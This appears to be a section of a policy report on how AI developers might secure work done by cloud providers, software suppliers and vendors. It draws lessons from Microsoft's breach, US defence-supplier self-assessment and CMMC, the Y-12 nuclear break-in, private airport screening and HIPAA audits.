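The Board also criticised Microsoft over Affirmed Networks, a company it had bought in 2020. Hackers had compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop, and in 2021 Microsoft let the laptop connect to its corporate network without detecting the compromise. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the signing key, so it is unclear whether they got it through the laptop. Either way, Microsoft let Affirmed's staff join its network before holding their equipment to its own standards.

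The Board judged the intrusion preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The US State Department, rather than Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. It used detailed logs that it paid extra for and that customers on cheaper plans did not have.

The hackers are known to have used the key only for email, so the case does not show that they could have reached model weights. It is relevant because a cloud company's login system also helps decide who may use an encryption key. Even if a developer sets the right permissions, someone who can forge the passes those permissions depend on could steal its weights.

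### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified. Microsoft had begun a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in late 2023 and expanded it after the report. By September 2024 it said it was devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. It had moved the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically, which removed the difference the hackers had exploited. It also added security to every employee's performance review and gave customers free access to more of its logs.

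In April 2025 Microsoft reported that one standard, hardened piece of software checked 90 per cent of the identity tokens for its own applications. This addresses the fault in the email system, because teams no longer have to write the check themselves. The remaining 10 per cent may include tokens for the oldest and most unusual applications, which could be attractive targets for attackers.

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the skill to judge what the commands did. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using China-based engineers on the department's systems. The escorts were a substitute control that satisfied access rules on paper. The case gives AI developers a reason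 to ask who actually administers their machines and from where.

The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so another review like theirs is unlikely. AI developers that want to compare their hosts now depend on what cloud companies choose to publish and on any inspection rights the developers can negotiate.

### Software suppliers

In spring 2026, OpenAI narrowly avoided harm from compromised outside software. On 31 March, attackers believed to have links to North Korea tampered with Axios, a widely used free software library (unrelated to the news site). Claims Journal's *OpenAI IDs Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's automated processes then downloaded and ran the malicious version.

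OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, its systems or its intellectual property, or had altered its software. The risk was that someone might pass off a fake program as OpenAI's. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026), the company took steps to protect the process that certifies its Mac applications as genuine and required all Mac users to update them.

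Anyone can download the library for free, so OpenAI had no supplier to vet with a questionnaire or bind by contract. The useful safeguards were therefore all on OpenAI's side. A developer can restrict its automated processes to versions that someone has already checked, and wait a few days before using new releases so that others have time to discover tampering. These rules have to apply to every automated process, because attackers need only one that fetches the latest version.

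Small teams can also get into a frontier developer directly. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. CBS News presented this as a sign of how vulnerable the leading developers are. It is evidence that an intrusion no longer takes a large organisation, but it does not show that three people could have taken the model weights, because a developer's outer systems should be much easier to enter than the ones that store its models.

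Barriers inside a company also limit the damage from tampered software. Anthropic lists scanning outside code and verifying software packages among its ASL-3 measures. If a tampered package got through, the default block on outgoing traffic that Anthropic introduced in 2026 should make it harder for the package to send out data it collected. The block covers Anthropic's own computing clusters, so it would not protect information stored on a supplier's systems.

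Bug bounties may be a poor way to find weaknesses that involve a supplier. A company can invite outsiders to attack its own systems, but it usually has no right to invite them to attack a supplier's. Researchers who follow the rules will therefore tend not to test the connections between the two, even though criminals will attack them. A developer that wants those connections tested has to get each supplier's permission in advance, preferably when it signs the contract.

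## Defence suppliers: self-reported and audited compliance

AI developers have published little about whether their suppliers follow their security rules. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a much longer public record on this. It buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Since 2016 it has made those that hold certain sensitive information meet the same 110 security requirements. Auditors, prosecutors and a whistleblower have since compared what some of these companies claimed with what they did.

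### How suppliers score themselves

The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, published by the US standards institute. They protect "controlled unclassified information", which is material such as technical drawings that the government restricts but does not classify. The areas covered include logins, access rights, removable storage, monitoring and incident response. A supplier accepts the requirements through a contract clause and must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves the information.

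The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the department's scoring method. A supplier starts at 110 and loses points for each requirement it does not meet, with larger deductions where failing to meet the requirement could do more damage.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Likely effect if missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | A serious break-in or theft of data | Letting only authorised users into the system |
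| 3 | 14 | Damage confined to one part of the system | Encrypting information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect damage | Not reusing old account names too soon |
| No score possible | 1 | Assessors have nothing to assess | A written security plan |

For two of the 44 five-point requirements, multifactor login and approved encryption, a supplier loses only 3 points if they are partly in place. The deductions add up to (44 × 5) + (14 × 3) + 51 = 313, so a supplier with a written plan and nothing else would score 110 − 313 = −203. A supplier that missed only 23 five-point requirements would meet 79 per cent of the list but score −5.

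Under this method, suppliers get almost no credit for partly implemented controls. A supplier that has rolled out a control to 75 per cent of its staff normally has to count it as missing. This is harsh but sensible, since an attacker will look for the other 25 per cent.

An exception, such as a laboratory machine that cannot run the required software, counts as met if the supplier describes it and any substitute measures in its security plan. A temporary fault also counts as met if the supplier is working through a plan to repair it, but a control that has never been in place does not, even if the supplier plans to introduce it. These rules separate exceptions from gaps quite well, although in a self-assessment the supplier decides which is which.

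The department rates its confidence in a self-reported score as "Low". The rating rises to "Medium" if trained government staff review the security plan, and to "High" if they also verify the controls, for example by examining recent scans or watching a demonstration of multifactor login. Even a "High" assessment does not require access to the supplier's network, so the assessors depend partly on what the supplier shows them.

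### What the auditors found

In 2018 the defence secretary asked the DoD Office of Inspector General to find out whether suppliers were protecting this information. Its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) began with a non-random sample of 26 of the 12,075 suppliers that had contracts worth $1 million or more. The auditors dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or did not involve the information, or because the suppliers kept it on government systems. They assessed the other nine, plus a tenth company from an earlier audit. For one of the ten they discussed only a security incident, so the counts below are effectively out of nine.

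| Weakness | Companies |
|---|---|
| Accounts did not lock soon enough after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| No consistent multifactor login | 7 |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 |
| Known software flaws left unrepaired for too long | 6 |
| Information on removable media unprotected | 6 |
| Activity reports not produced or reviewed | 3 |
| Access rights wider than people's jobs required | 3 |
| Poor physical security | 2 |
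| Failure to look for software flaws | 2 |
| No oversight of an outside firm that protected the network | 1 |
| Security incidents not recorded | 1 |

The figure for multifactor login may be too low, because the audit's detailed account lists nine companies that did not use it everywhere. One company's administrator said it was a financial hardship for small businesses. Another company thought its strong building security made multifactor login unnecessary, although building security does not stop someone from logging in remotely with a stolen password. A third company introduced it during the audit, so cost was not always the obstacle.

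The counts for passwords and lockouts are more debatable. The DoD Inspector General wanted the department to require passwords of at least 15 characters and a lockout after three failed attempts or 15 minutes of inactivity. The department's chief information officer replied that federal rules did not allow the department to require this of suppliers. When a standard does not set these numbers, a supplier and an auditor can disagree in good faith about whether the supplier complies. The Inspector General still lists two of the audit's recommendations as open.

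The nine companies were chosen by judgement, so their results cannot give a failure rate for all 12,075. They held 3,374 contracts, an average of about 375 each, so they were hardly typical. The audit is better evidence of the kinds of failure to expect. Most of the common failures were in basic controls that the companies had already promised to have.

The department had failed too. Its contracting offices had no process for checking suppliers' security before awarding contracts. They did not always know which contracts involved the information, and they did not consistently mark it, so the department could not tell how much of its information suppliers held. In one case, classified information stayed on a company's commercial cloud and webmail for almost two years because neither the company nor the agency in charge acted promptly. Suppliers reported only 248 security incidents in the 40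 months to June 2018. For an industry of this size, the low number probably reflects poor detection and reporting more than a lack of attacks.

In 2020 the department began requiring contracting officers to verify suppliers' compliance. But the rule applied only to new or extended contracts, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* pointed out in 2022. Two suppliers with identical duties could therefore face different checks because they signed on different dates.

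The DoD Office of Inspector General's special report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) drew partly on fraud investigations. It helps identify what goes wrong, but it cannot show how often, because investigators look at companies they already suspect.

The department's own assessors have examined suppliers and the firms that want to certify them. The clearest account of how a self-assessment compares with theirs comes from The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits those firms and had to meet the 110 requirements itself. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a fault to their managers may appear to be reporting their own poor performance. The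 Cyber AB benefits from demand for outside assessment, but this admission is embarrassing enough to be credible. The organisation also says that some firms that applied to become assessors, hoping to sell their expertise in this standard, failed the government's assessment.

### The MORSECORP settlement

The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025) describes a large gap between a company's self-reported score and its assessed one. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142.

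A score of 104 means that a company has failed at most six requirements. A score of −142 means that it has lost 252 points, which takes at least 56 failures, more than half the list. Because unfinished controls count as missing, MORSECORP's network may have been better protected than −142 suggests, but the company should have applied the same rule when it scored itself. Deterioration alone doesn't explain the gap between the two scores, since the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

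MORSECORP also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan until January 2021, the month it reported its score. Until September 2022 it used an outside company to host its email without making sure, as the department required, that the host met the security standard.

The company did not correct its score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The government had learned of the problem through a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly claim government money they are not entitled to. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, MORSECORP's head of security brought the suit.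 That person received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement over a supplier's failure to update its own score after a lower outside assessment. The settlement gives suppliers a reason to correct their scores quickly, but it may also tempt some to avoid outside assessments, because a company that never learns its true score is harder to accuse of knowingly reporting a wrong one.

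### Why a settlement gives no typical rate

The 246-point difference in MORSECORP was large, but the case became public because an insider knew the true score, was willing to sue, and persuaded the government that the claim was strong. Cases with smaller errors, or without such an insider, rarely get that far. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP as only the ninth settlement since the Justice Department began pursuing such cases in 2021.

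The nine settlements alone cannot show how common overstated security is among suppliers, because nobody knows how likely a dishonest or careless supplier is to be caught. If 1 per cent of the 12,075 companies in the Inspector General's pool (about 120) had badly overstated their security, the government would have caught about one in 13 of them. If half had done so, it would have caught about one in 670.

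The Justice Department has continued to reach settlements, which show that compliance failures happen. On 3 November 2026 it announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations of missing security plans, inaccurate assessments and an unvetted cloud provider that stored engineering documents. The government did not allege that any data was stolen. Both cases involved an unvetted outside host, so AI developers should check where their vendors store material.

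### Certification by outside assessors

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to address unreliable self-assessment. It announced the programme in 2020, after the Inspector General's audit, and simplified it from five levels to three in 2021. CMMC mostly keeps the existing requirements but changes who checks compliance. The table shows the programme as designed and as it stood in late 2026.

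| Level | Information the supplier holds | Requirements | Who checks, as designed | Who checks during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the supplier | The supplier, every three years |
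| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years | Contracts may not require an assessment |

Suppliers at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Subcontractors that handle the information must have the appropriate level too before they can receive the contract. DoD CIO's *About CMMC*, the programme's official page, adds that a Level 2 supplier may leave some requirements unfinished but must complete them within 180 days.

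The federal regulation *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, published in the eCFR, covers both self-assessments and audited assessments. It uses the same deductions as the older method and accepts only final documents as evidence, not drafts.

MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* sets out the original timetable. Self-assessments began in November 2025. Outside certification was due to follow in November 2026 for Level 2 and in 2027 for Level 3, with the full programme in force in 2028. The Cyber AB reported in August 2026 that about 2,000 suppliers had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, ahead of the planned requirement. This figure counts only companies that passed, so it does not measure how many failed or how inaccurate suppliers' earlier self-reported scores were.

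### Cost and the shortage of assessors

Small firms make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and their main objection is cost. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing on 18 November that it had received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per person, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). The department had estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type.

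These figures measure different things. Much of the $200,000 would pay for controls that the supplier has been required to have since it first accepted the clause, and only part would pay for someone to check them. A supplier that complains about the whole sum may not have met the requirements before. The cost is still hard for a five-person firm to bear, and the department also loses if the firm leaves the market.

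Suppliers also complain that they cannot tell what to protect. If a customer marks a whole package of documents as sensitive when only a few pages are, the supplier has to secure every system that handles the package. Another witness said that engineering drawings cannot be split up without removing details a subcontractor needs. The auditors criticised the department's marking of documents in 2019, and it was still a leading complaint in 2026.

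The Cyber AB counts more than 110 accredited assessor firms and 1,100 certified individual assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who think the department needs thousands of assessor firms rather than about 100. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a trade association for suppliers, says the shortage of assessors is pushing up prices.

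Assessors issued 2,000 certificates in about 18 months, or roughly 110 a month. Each certificate lasts three years, so at that pace they could keep about 4,000 companies certified at a time. PreVeil, a software company, protects this kind of information for more than 3,000 small and medium-sized suppliers, so its customers alone could take up three-quarters of that capacity. The Cyber AB expects the number of assessors to keep growing and to be sufficient by the end of 2028.

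GAO had warned about this in March 2026. It found that the department relied on private firms to carry out the assessments but had no documented plan for a shortage of firms. Officials told GAO they could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not solve the shortage, and that too many could defeat the programme's purpose.

### The pause in July 2026

On 13 July the department suspended the second phase of CMMC, four months before outside certification was due to become a requirement. The War Department (2026) gave the cost to small businesses as its main reason and acknowledged that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. According to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, officials may not require outside or government certification in new contracts during the pause, and must remove the requirement from existing ones. The 110 requirements still apply, and according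 to NCMBC's supplier guide, *CMMC Updates*, suppliers must still report incidents within 72 hours and pass the requirements to subcontractors.

The department now relies mainly on self-assessments, which its own method rates "Low" for confidence, and a few government-led assessments. The Cyber AB says self-assessment has failed and that even the threat of the False Claims Act has not made it reliable. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but the audit and its own experience support its view. MORSECORP's false score stood for more than two years while the Act was in force.

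SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. The responses came largely from the companies that would have had to pay. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants less emphasis on point-in-time assessments. Her criticism is fair, because a supplier can change its network the day after an assessment and not be assessed again for three years. Replacing those assessments with self-reports would not fix the problem, but more frequent automated checks might.

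Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October. The pause was still in force at the hearing on 18 November.

Each main contractor decides how strictly to treat its subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer survey by Redspin, a firm that sells assessments, in which 23 per cent of main contractors were relaxing their certification requirements and 40 per cent were undecided. More than three-quarters of subcontractors had heard nothing from their main contractor about the pause. Two subcontractors that hold the same kind of drawings may therefore face different checks if they work for different main contractors.

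### What carries over to AI developers

A frontier AI developer that asks its data vendors or testers to score themselves should expect optimistic answers, even from vendors that try to be honest. Staff will be reluctant to report their own failings, and a company that has completed 75 per cent of a control will be inclined to count it as met. The developer can adopt the department's strict treatment of unfinished work and its practice of labelling each score with how it was obtained.

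An AI developer would also have far fewer outside parties to check. A shortage of assessors is a serious problem for a buyer with tens of thousands of suppliers, but a developer with twenty data vendors and testers could send its own staff to inspect each of them every year. Vendors would then not be paying their own assessors, as CMMC suppliers do. Cloud companies are harder to check, because a developer that depends on one for computing power is less able to insist on inspections.

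No common standard exists for the contractors and partners that AI developers delegate work to. A developer could adopt NIST SP 800-171 to help protect rater instructions, passwords and other material that vendors hold. But its requirements concern the confidentiality of information. Anthropic's contractor platforms could have met all 110 and still run without biological classifiers. A test environment meant to contain a model could also have met them all with an open internet connection. The developer would have to write its own requirements for those safeguards and decide how heavily to weight them.

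The legal penalty is the part of the defence system that transfers least well to AI developers. The False Claims Act protects government money, so it does not cover a vendor that misleads a private developer. The developer could end the contract or sue, but a head of security at the vendor who reported the deception would have no right to a share of the proceeds. Under Anthropic's policy at least, that person would also have no clear claim to protection from retaliation. A developer could use its contracts to offer vendors' staff rewards for reporting, and it would need to promise not to punish a vendor that promptly corrects its own score.

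Even a powerful buyer can back down, as the Defense Department did when certification risked slowing production and driving away suppliers. An AI developer with a release date and only one firm able to do a particular test in time will face similar pressure. Checking a second firm beforehand would put it in a stronger position.

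## Nuclear sites, airport screening and health data

The audits of defence suppliers measured companies against a standard, so they cannot show whether the government would have protected the same information better. US airports and health care allow a fairer comparison, because private and government screeners follow the same procedures, and hospitals and their contractors must meet the same security rules for patients' records. Contractors run the nuclear weapons sites, so there is no in-house group to compare them with, but a break-in at one site led to an unusually detailed account of how delegated security can fail.

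### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. They hit the wall with a hammer and, according to Security Magazine, defaced it with spray paint and blood.

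A month later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), for which investigators interviewed federal officials, contractors, guards and alarm operators. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the site, had divided the site's security between two companies. B&W Y-12 managed the site, including its cameras, sensors and tests of the security systems. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied and trained the guards under a separate contract with the NNSA. Neither company worked for the other, so only federal officials had authority over both.

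The split between the guards' contractor and the managing contractor had already caused trouble by 2006, when inspectors found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guards' contractor could have given the managing contractor the right measurements before construction, but did not.

### Broken cameras and ignored alarms

One fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the zone around the building, was also not working, and neither security nor maintenance staff knew how long it had been off. Staff who tested the equipment checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its functions worked.

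The repair requirement became weaker at each level. The Energy Department required staff to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but the NNSA's own policy set no deadline. A senior contractor official at Y-12 gave investigators a figure of five to ten days, then acknowledged that the site treated its repair times as a goal. Y-12 also classed its cameras as less than critical, so a firm deadline for critical equipment would not have covered them. The Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas, also under the NNSA, classed its cameras as critical.

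Y-12 reclassified its cameras within a day of the break-in, and the broken one was working when investigators toured the site within the following month, so the repair itself was evidently not the obstacle. Money and staff were part of the problem. Maintenance workers also had to install new equipment under an $85 million security programme, and the site had not hired more of them, so repairs of existing equipment waited. In December 2011 the NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guards' contractor responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site and reducing others. Patrols can substitute for a broken camera, so one company was cutting them while the other company's unrepaired equipment made them more necessary.

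The alarms went off, and an officer inside the building checked them with a movable camera, which the rules allowed for this purpose only if it was locked in position. The camera showed the protesters, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived at night without warning. The NNSA questioned this explanation, and the site's shift office told investigators that such work needed approval involving both contractors. The first officer to drive to the building did not notice the protesters until they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered.

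The guards' working conditions encouraged what look like individual mistakes. Nobody told the guards at the start of a shift which equipment was broken, so they often found out when they tried to use it. A senior NNSA security official thought that false alarms and the constant use of improvised substitutes might have made them complacent. Research on workarounds in factories and offices would predict a similar effect.

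### Why federal overseers held back

Federal officials at Y-12 received a daily list of all faulty equipment. They told investigators that they could not press the managing contractor to repair it, because the NNSA had adopted a system that left contractors to assure their own performance. If the contractor had identified a fault and put a "compensatory measure" in place, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm sounded, the officials believed they had no grounds to act. One had been instructed to judge whether contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did it. Another acknowledged that some repairs might never be made because of their cost, which would make the compensatory measures permanent.

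Formally, each broken camera with a compensatory measure was an exception rather than a gap, but nobody assessed the faults together. One officer can stand in for one broken camera, but cannot watch ten stretches of the same fence at once if ten cameras are out. At Pantex, federal officials had to approve each compensatory measure, which gave someone outside the contractor a reason to ask how long it would last. NNSA officials told the investigators that similar sites repaired critical equipment within 24 hours, but the investigators did not have time to verify this, so the evidence that other sites did better is weak.

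The NNSA rated security at Y-12 highly, largely because it relied on quarterly reports based on the contractors' assessments of themselves. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, the Energy Department's own security office also assessed the site and found a high probability that its systems would detect an intruder. That was arguably correct, since the alarms sounded in July, but the assessment covered only the alarm system and did not test whether the guards would respond properly.

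### Later inspections of Y-12

After the break-in, the NNSA placed the guards' contract under the managing contractor, so that one company was responsible for both the equipment and the people who relied on it. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that the NNSA gave B&W Y-12 thirty days to explain why it should not lose its contract.

On the night of 29 August, the day the investigators published their report, an inspector riding with a WSI-Oak Ridge official found a copy of the next day's security knowledge test in the patrol vehicle, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. The inspectors had to stop and rewrite the test. It had been circulated in an email that asked whether the questions suited Y-12 but gave no specific instructions for keeping them secret. An earlier inquiry had found that two guards saw computer simulations of four test scenarios before a performance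 test. A good score on a test that people have seen in advance falsely reassures an overseer, as a flattering self-assessment does.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) followed up on a June 2004 recommendation that the department manage its access controls and personnel security as one system. Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting the NNSA's requirement to do this. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes the auditors' finding that the work was poor enough to need extensive re-engineering.

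### Private and federal screeners at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening passengers and baggage at about 450 US commercial airports, and its own employees do the screening at most of them. Before the attacks of September 2001, airlines hired private companies to do it. After a two-year trial of private screeners at five airports, the Screening Partnership Program has allowed any airport to apply for them since 2004.

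The TSA chooses and pays the company, and remains responsible for security. The private screeners follow the same procedures as federal ones, meet the same hiring and training standards, and must receive pay and benefits at least equal to theirs. The law allows a contract only if the TSA certifies that the company will protect passengers at least as well as federal staff would. This makes the programme a fairly clean test of whether it matters who employs the staff. It is much weaker evidence about contractors who write their own procedures or choose their own equipment, as many AI testing firms do.

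In 2008 the TSA published a comparison of six private airports with federal ones, using five measures such as waiting times and screeners' test results. It called an airport "average" if it scored within one standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) of the mean for its category, and most of the private airports were average. If results follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of all airports count as average. If private airports were half a standard deviation worse, about 62 per cent of them would still count as average, and six airports are too few to detect that difference. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) criticised the TSA for carrying out no statistical tests and for not explaining its choice of measures.

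GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) made its own comparison of each of the 16 privately screened airports then in the programme with its category average and the national average, using four measures from 2009 to 2011.

| Measure | What it tests | Private airports against their category average |
|---|---|---|
| Threat image detection | Whether screeners spot fake weapons that software adds to X-ray images | Above average in about half of cases |
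| Recertification | How many required annual tests screeners pass at the first attempt | Above average in most cases |
| Conduct evaluations | How well staff instruct and treat passengers | Most of the private airports evaluated were below average |
| Covert tests | Whether testers can get knives, guns or fake bombs through | Classified |

The conduct evaluations covered only the six largest private airports, and only in 2011. The covert tests bear most directly on security, but their results are not public. The results would be hard to interpret anyway, because airports chose their own tests until the TSA began standardising them in 2011.

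GAO described the differences as slight and did not attribute them to the type of screener. Checkpoint layouts, airline schedules and the mix of travellers affect results. An airport near a tourist attraction, for example, sees more infrequent flyers, who are more likely to carry something prohibited. The private airports were also not a random group, since each had applied to join. Managers at three of the six private airports that GAO visited for its 2009 review said the TSA had suggested they apply because the agency was short of staff. If those airports were harder to staff, the comparison would be somewhat unfair to the private companies.

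### How the TSA checks its contractors

The TSA reviews each private company every month on up to ten measures. A company that falls below the required level may have to take corrective action or may lose its contract, and at two large airports a company could earn a bonus for exceeding that level. In *How Privatized Screening is Reshaping Security at Select U.S. Airports*, Airport Improvement quotes an airport official who says a TSA employee also audits the screeners every day. The official thinks private screeners do better than federal ones, but GAO's mixed results do not support such a general claim.

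For years the TSA could not say whether the programme as a whole met the legal requirement. It stored the results of the monthly reviews on paper and did not regularly compare private and federal airports. It collected the companies' own figures on staff turnover, absence and injuries, but did not verify them or require the companies to use its definitions, so GAO could not use the figures. Grover (2014) told Congress in *Screening Partnership Program* that the TSA had since produced an annual comparison, and that an internal directive now required it to verify each year that private screening was at least as good as federal screening.

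Costs have also been hard to compare. The TSA estimated in 2007 that private screening cost about 17 per cent more, then cut the figure to 3 per cent in 2011 after correcting some of its methods. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2015) still found the agency's cost estimates unreliable, partly because they left out some federal costs such as retirement benefits. The TSA rejects any bid above its own estimate, so an estimate that is too low could leave a contractor without enough money to do the work well.

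### The covert tests of 2015

In September 2015, John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told a Senate subcommittee about a round of covert tests (*Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, 2015). He said auditors with no special training tested checkpoints at eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners. Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent at every airport.

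The exact figures are secret, but ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. If that figure is right and describes the same tests, the auditors ran about nine tests at each airport and screeners passed three in all, too few for the auditors to detect a modest difference between private and federal screeners.

Roth attributed the failures to technology, TSA procedures and human error. Private and federal screeners used the same technology and procedures, so changing the employer would not have corrected those problems. Keeping the work in-house had not protected the TSA from such failures. In 2014 Roth's office had found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million on it over that period.

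According to the same testimony, private screening companies faced monthly reviews and could lose their contracts, but the TSA checked the work it delegated to airport authorities much less closely. These authorities guard the perimeter and examine the criminal records of people who apply to work in secure areas. Roth found no clear structure of responsibility at most airports. At larger airports, TSA inspectors might review as few as 1 per cent of workers' applications, and they generally saw photocopies, which can make forgeries hard to spot. Thousands of records appeared to contain incomplete or inaccurate personal details.

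In 2026 the US government considered much wider use of private screeners. A White House budget proposal would have required small airports to use them, Government Executive (2026) reported. In May the TSA introduced a programme called Gold+, under which private companies would manage the screening technology as well as the staff. In August it said it would drop Gold+ and return to the existing programme, according to Rego (2026). GAO's comparison would have been a poor guide to either plan, because it covered airports that had volunteered and screeners who used equipment supplied by the TSA.

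Private screening may have an advantage that GAO did not measure. *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program*, from Springer Nature Communities, notes that airports with private screeners were potentially less exposed to the government shutdown of March 2026, when federal screeners went unpaid and some resigned or stayed at home.

### Hospitals and their contractors

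The health data audits come closest to a direct comparison between organisations and the companies they delegate to. The US law HIPAA sets security rules for "covered entities", such as hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers, and for "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' information for them. The health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the law, published the results of its audits in the *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020).

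The auditors sorted covered bodies by size, type, location and ownership, then selected 166 at random, leaving out any they were already investigating. About nine in ten were health care providers, and more than half of these were medical practitioners. Each covered body listed its contractors, and the auditors combined the lists and randomly selected 41 firms, including billing companies, insurance agencies, IT firms and lawyers. Contractors that a covered body forgot to list could not be selected, so the sample probably left out some of the least supervised contractors.

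The covered bodies and contractors submitted documents, and the auditors rated their compliance from 1 (full) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). The auditors checked all 41 contractors on security. To limit the work, they checked only 63 randomly chosen covered bodies on security and examined the other 103 on patients' rights and how they notify people of breaches.

The security audits covered two duties. The first, risk analysis, is a thorough assessment of the threats to all the electronic patient information an organisation holds. The second, risk management, means putting measures in place to reduce those risks to a reasonable level. The table counts ratings of 1 or 2 as adequate.

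| Item | Covered bodies | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate risk analysis | 9 of 63 (14%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| No serious attempt at risk analysis | 13 of 63 (21%) | 6 of 41 (15%) |
| Adequate risk management | 4 of 63 (6%) | 5 of 41 (12%) |
| No serious attempt at risk management | 16 of 63 (25%) | 7 of 41 (17%) |
| Reported having had no breach | 5 of 103 (5%) | 32 of 41 (78%) |
| Adequate content in breach notices, among those with breaches | 29 of 98 (30%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

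Contractors did slightly better on every security item, but the groups were too small for this to mean much. If two fewer contractors had produced an adequate risk analysis, the covered bodies would have been ahead on that item. The auditors would have needed about 2,300 organisations in each group to reliably detect a real difference between 14 and 17 per cent. It is safer to conclude that both groups did badly and that the audits found no sign that contractors were much worse.

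Many of the covered bodies also relied on outside firms to carry out or manage their risk analyses, and the auditors found that these firms frequently failed to meet the requirements. Some organisations assumed that buying a security product satisfied the rules. Others submitted records of what a security company had done for them, but no risk analysis showing why it was done. Delegation may therefore be part of the reason for the covered bodies' weak scores, although the auditors did not publish separate results for those that did the work themselves.

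The groups differed far more in the breaches they reported. Almost all the covered bodies reported a breach, but 32 of the 41 contractors reported none. Some contractors may hold few records, and a law firm has fewer chances than a hospital to send a patient's file to the wrong address. But many contractors had not understood that they had to report breaches, and the auditors advised contractors to get better at recognising them. A hospital that relies on its contractors to report breaches may never learn of one that it is legally required to tell patients about.

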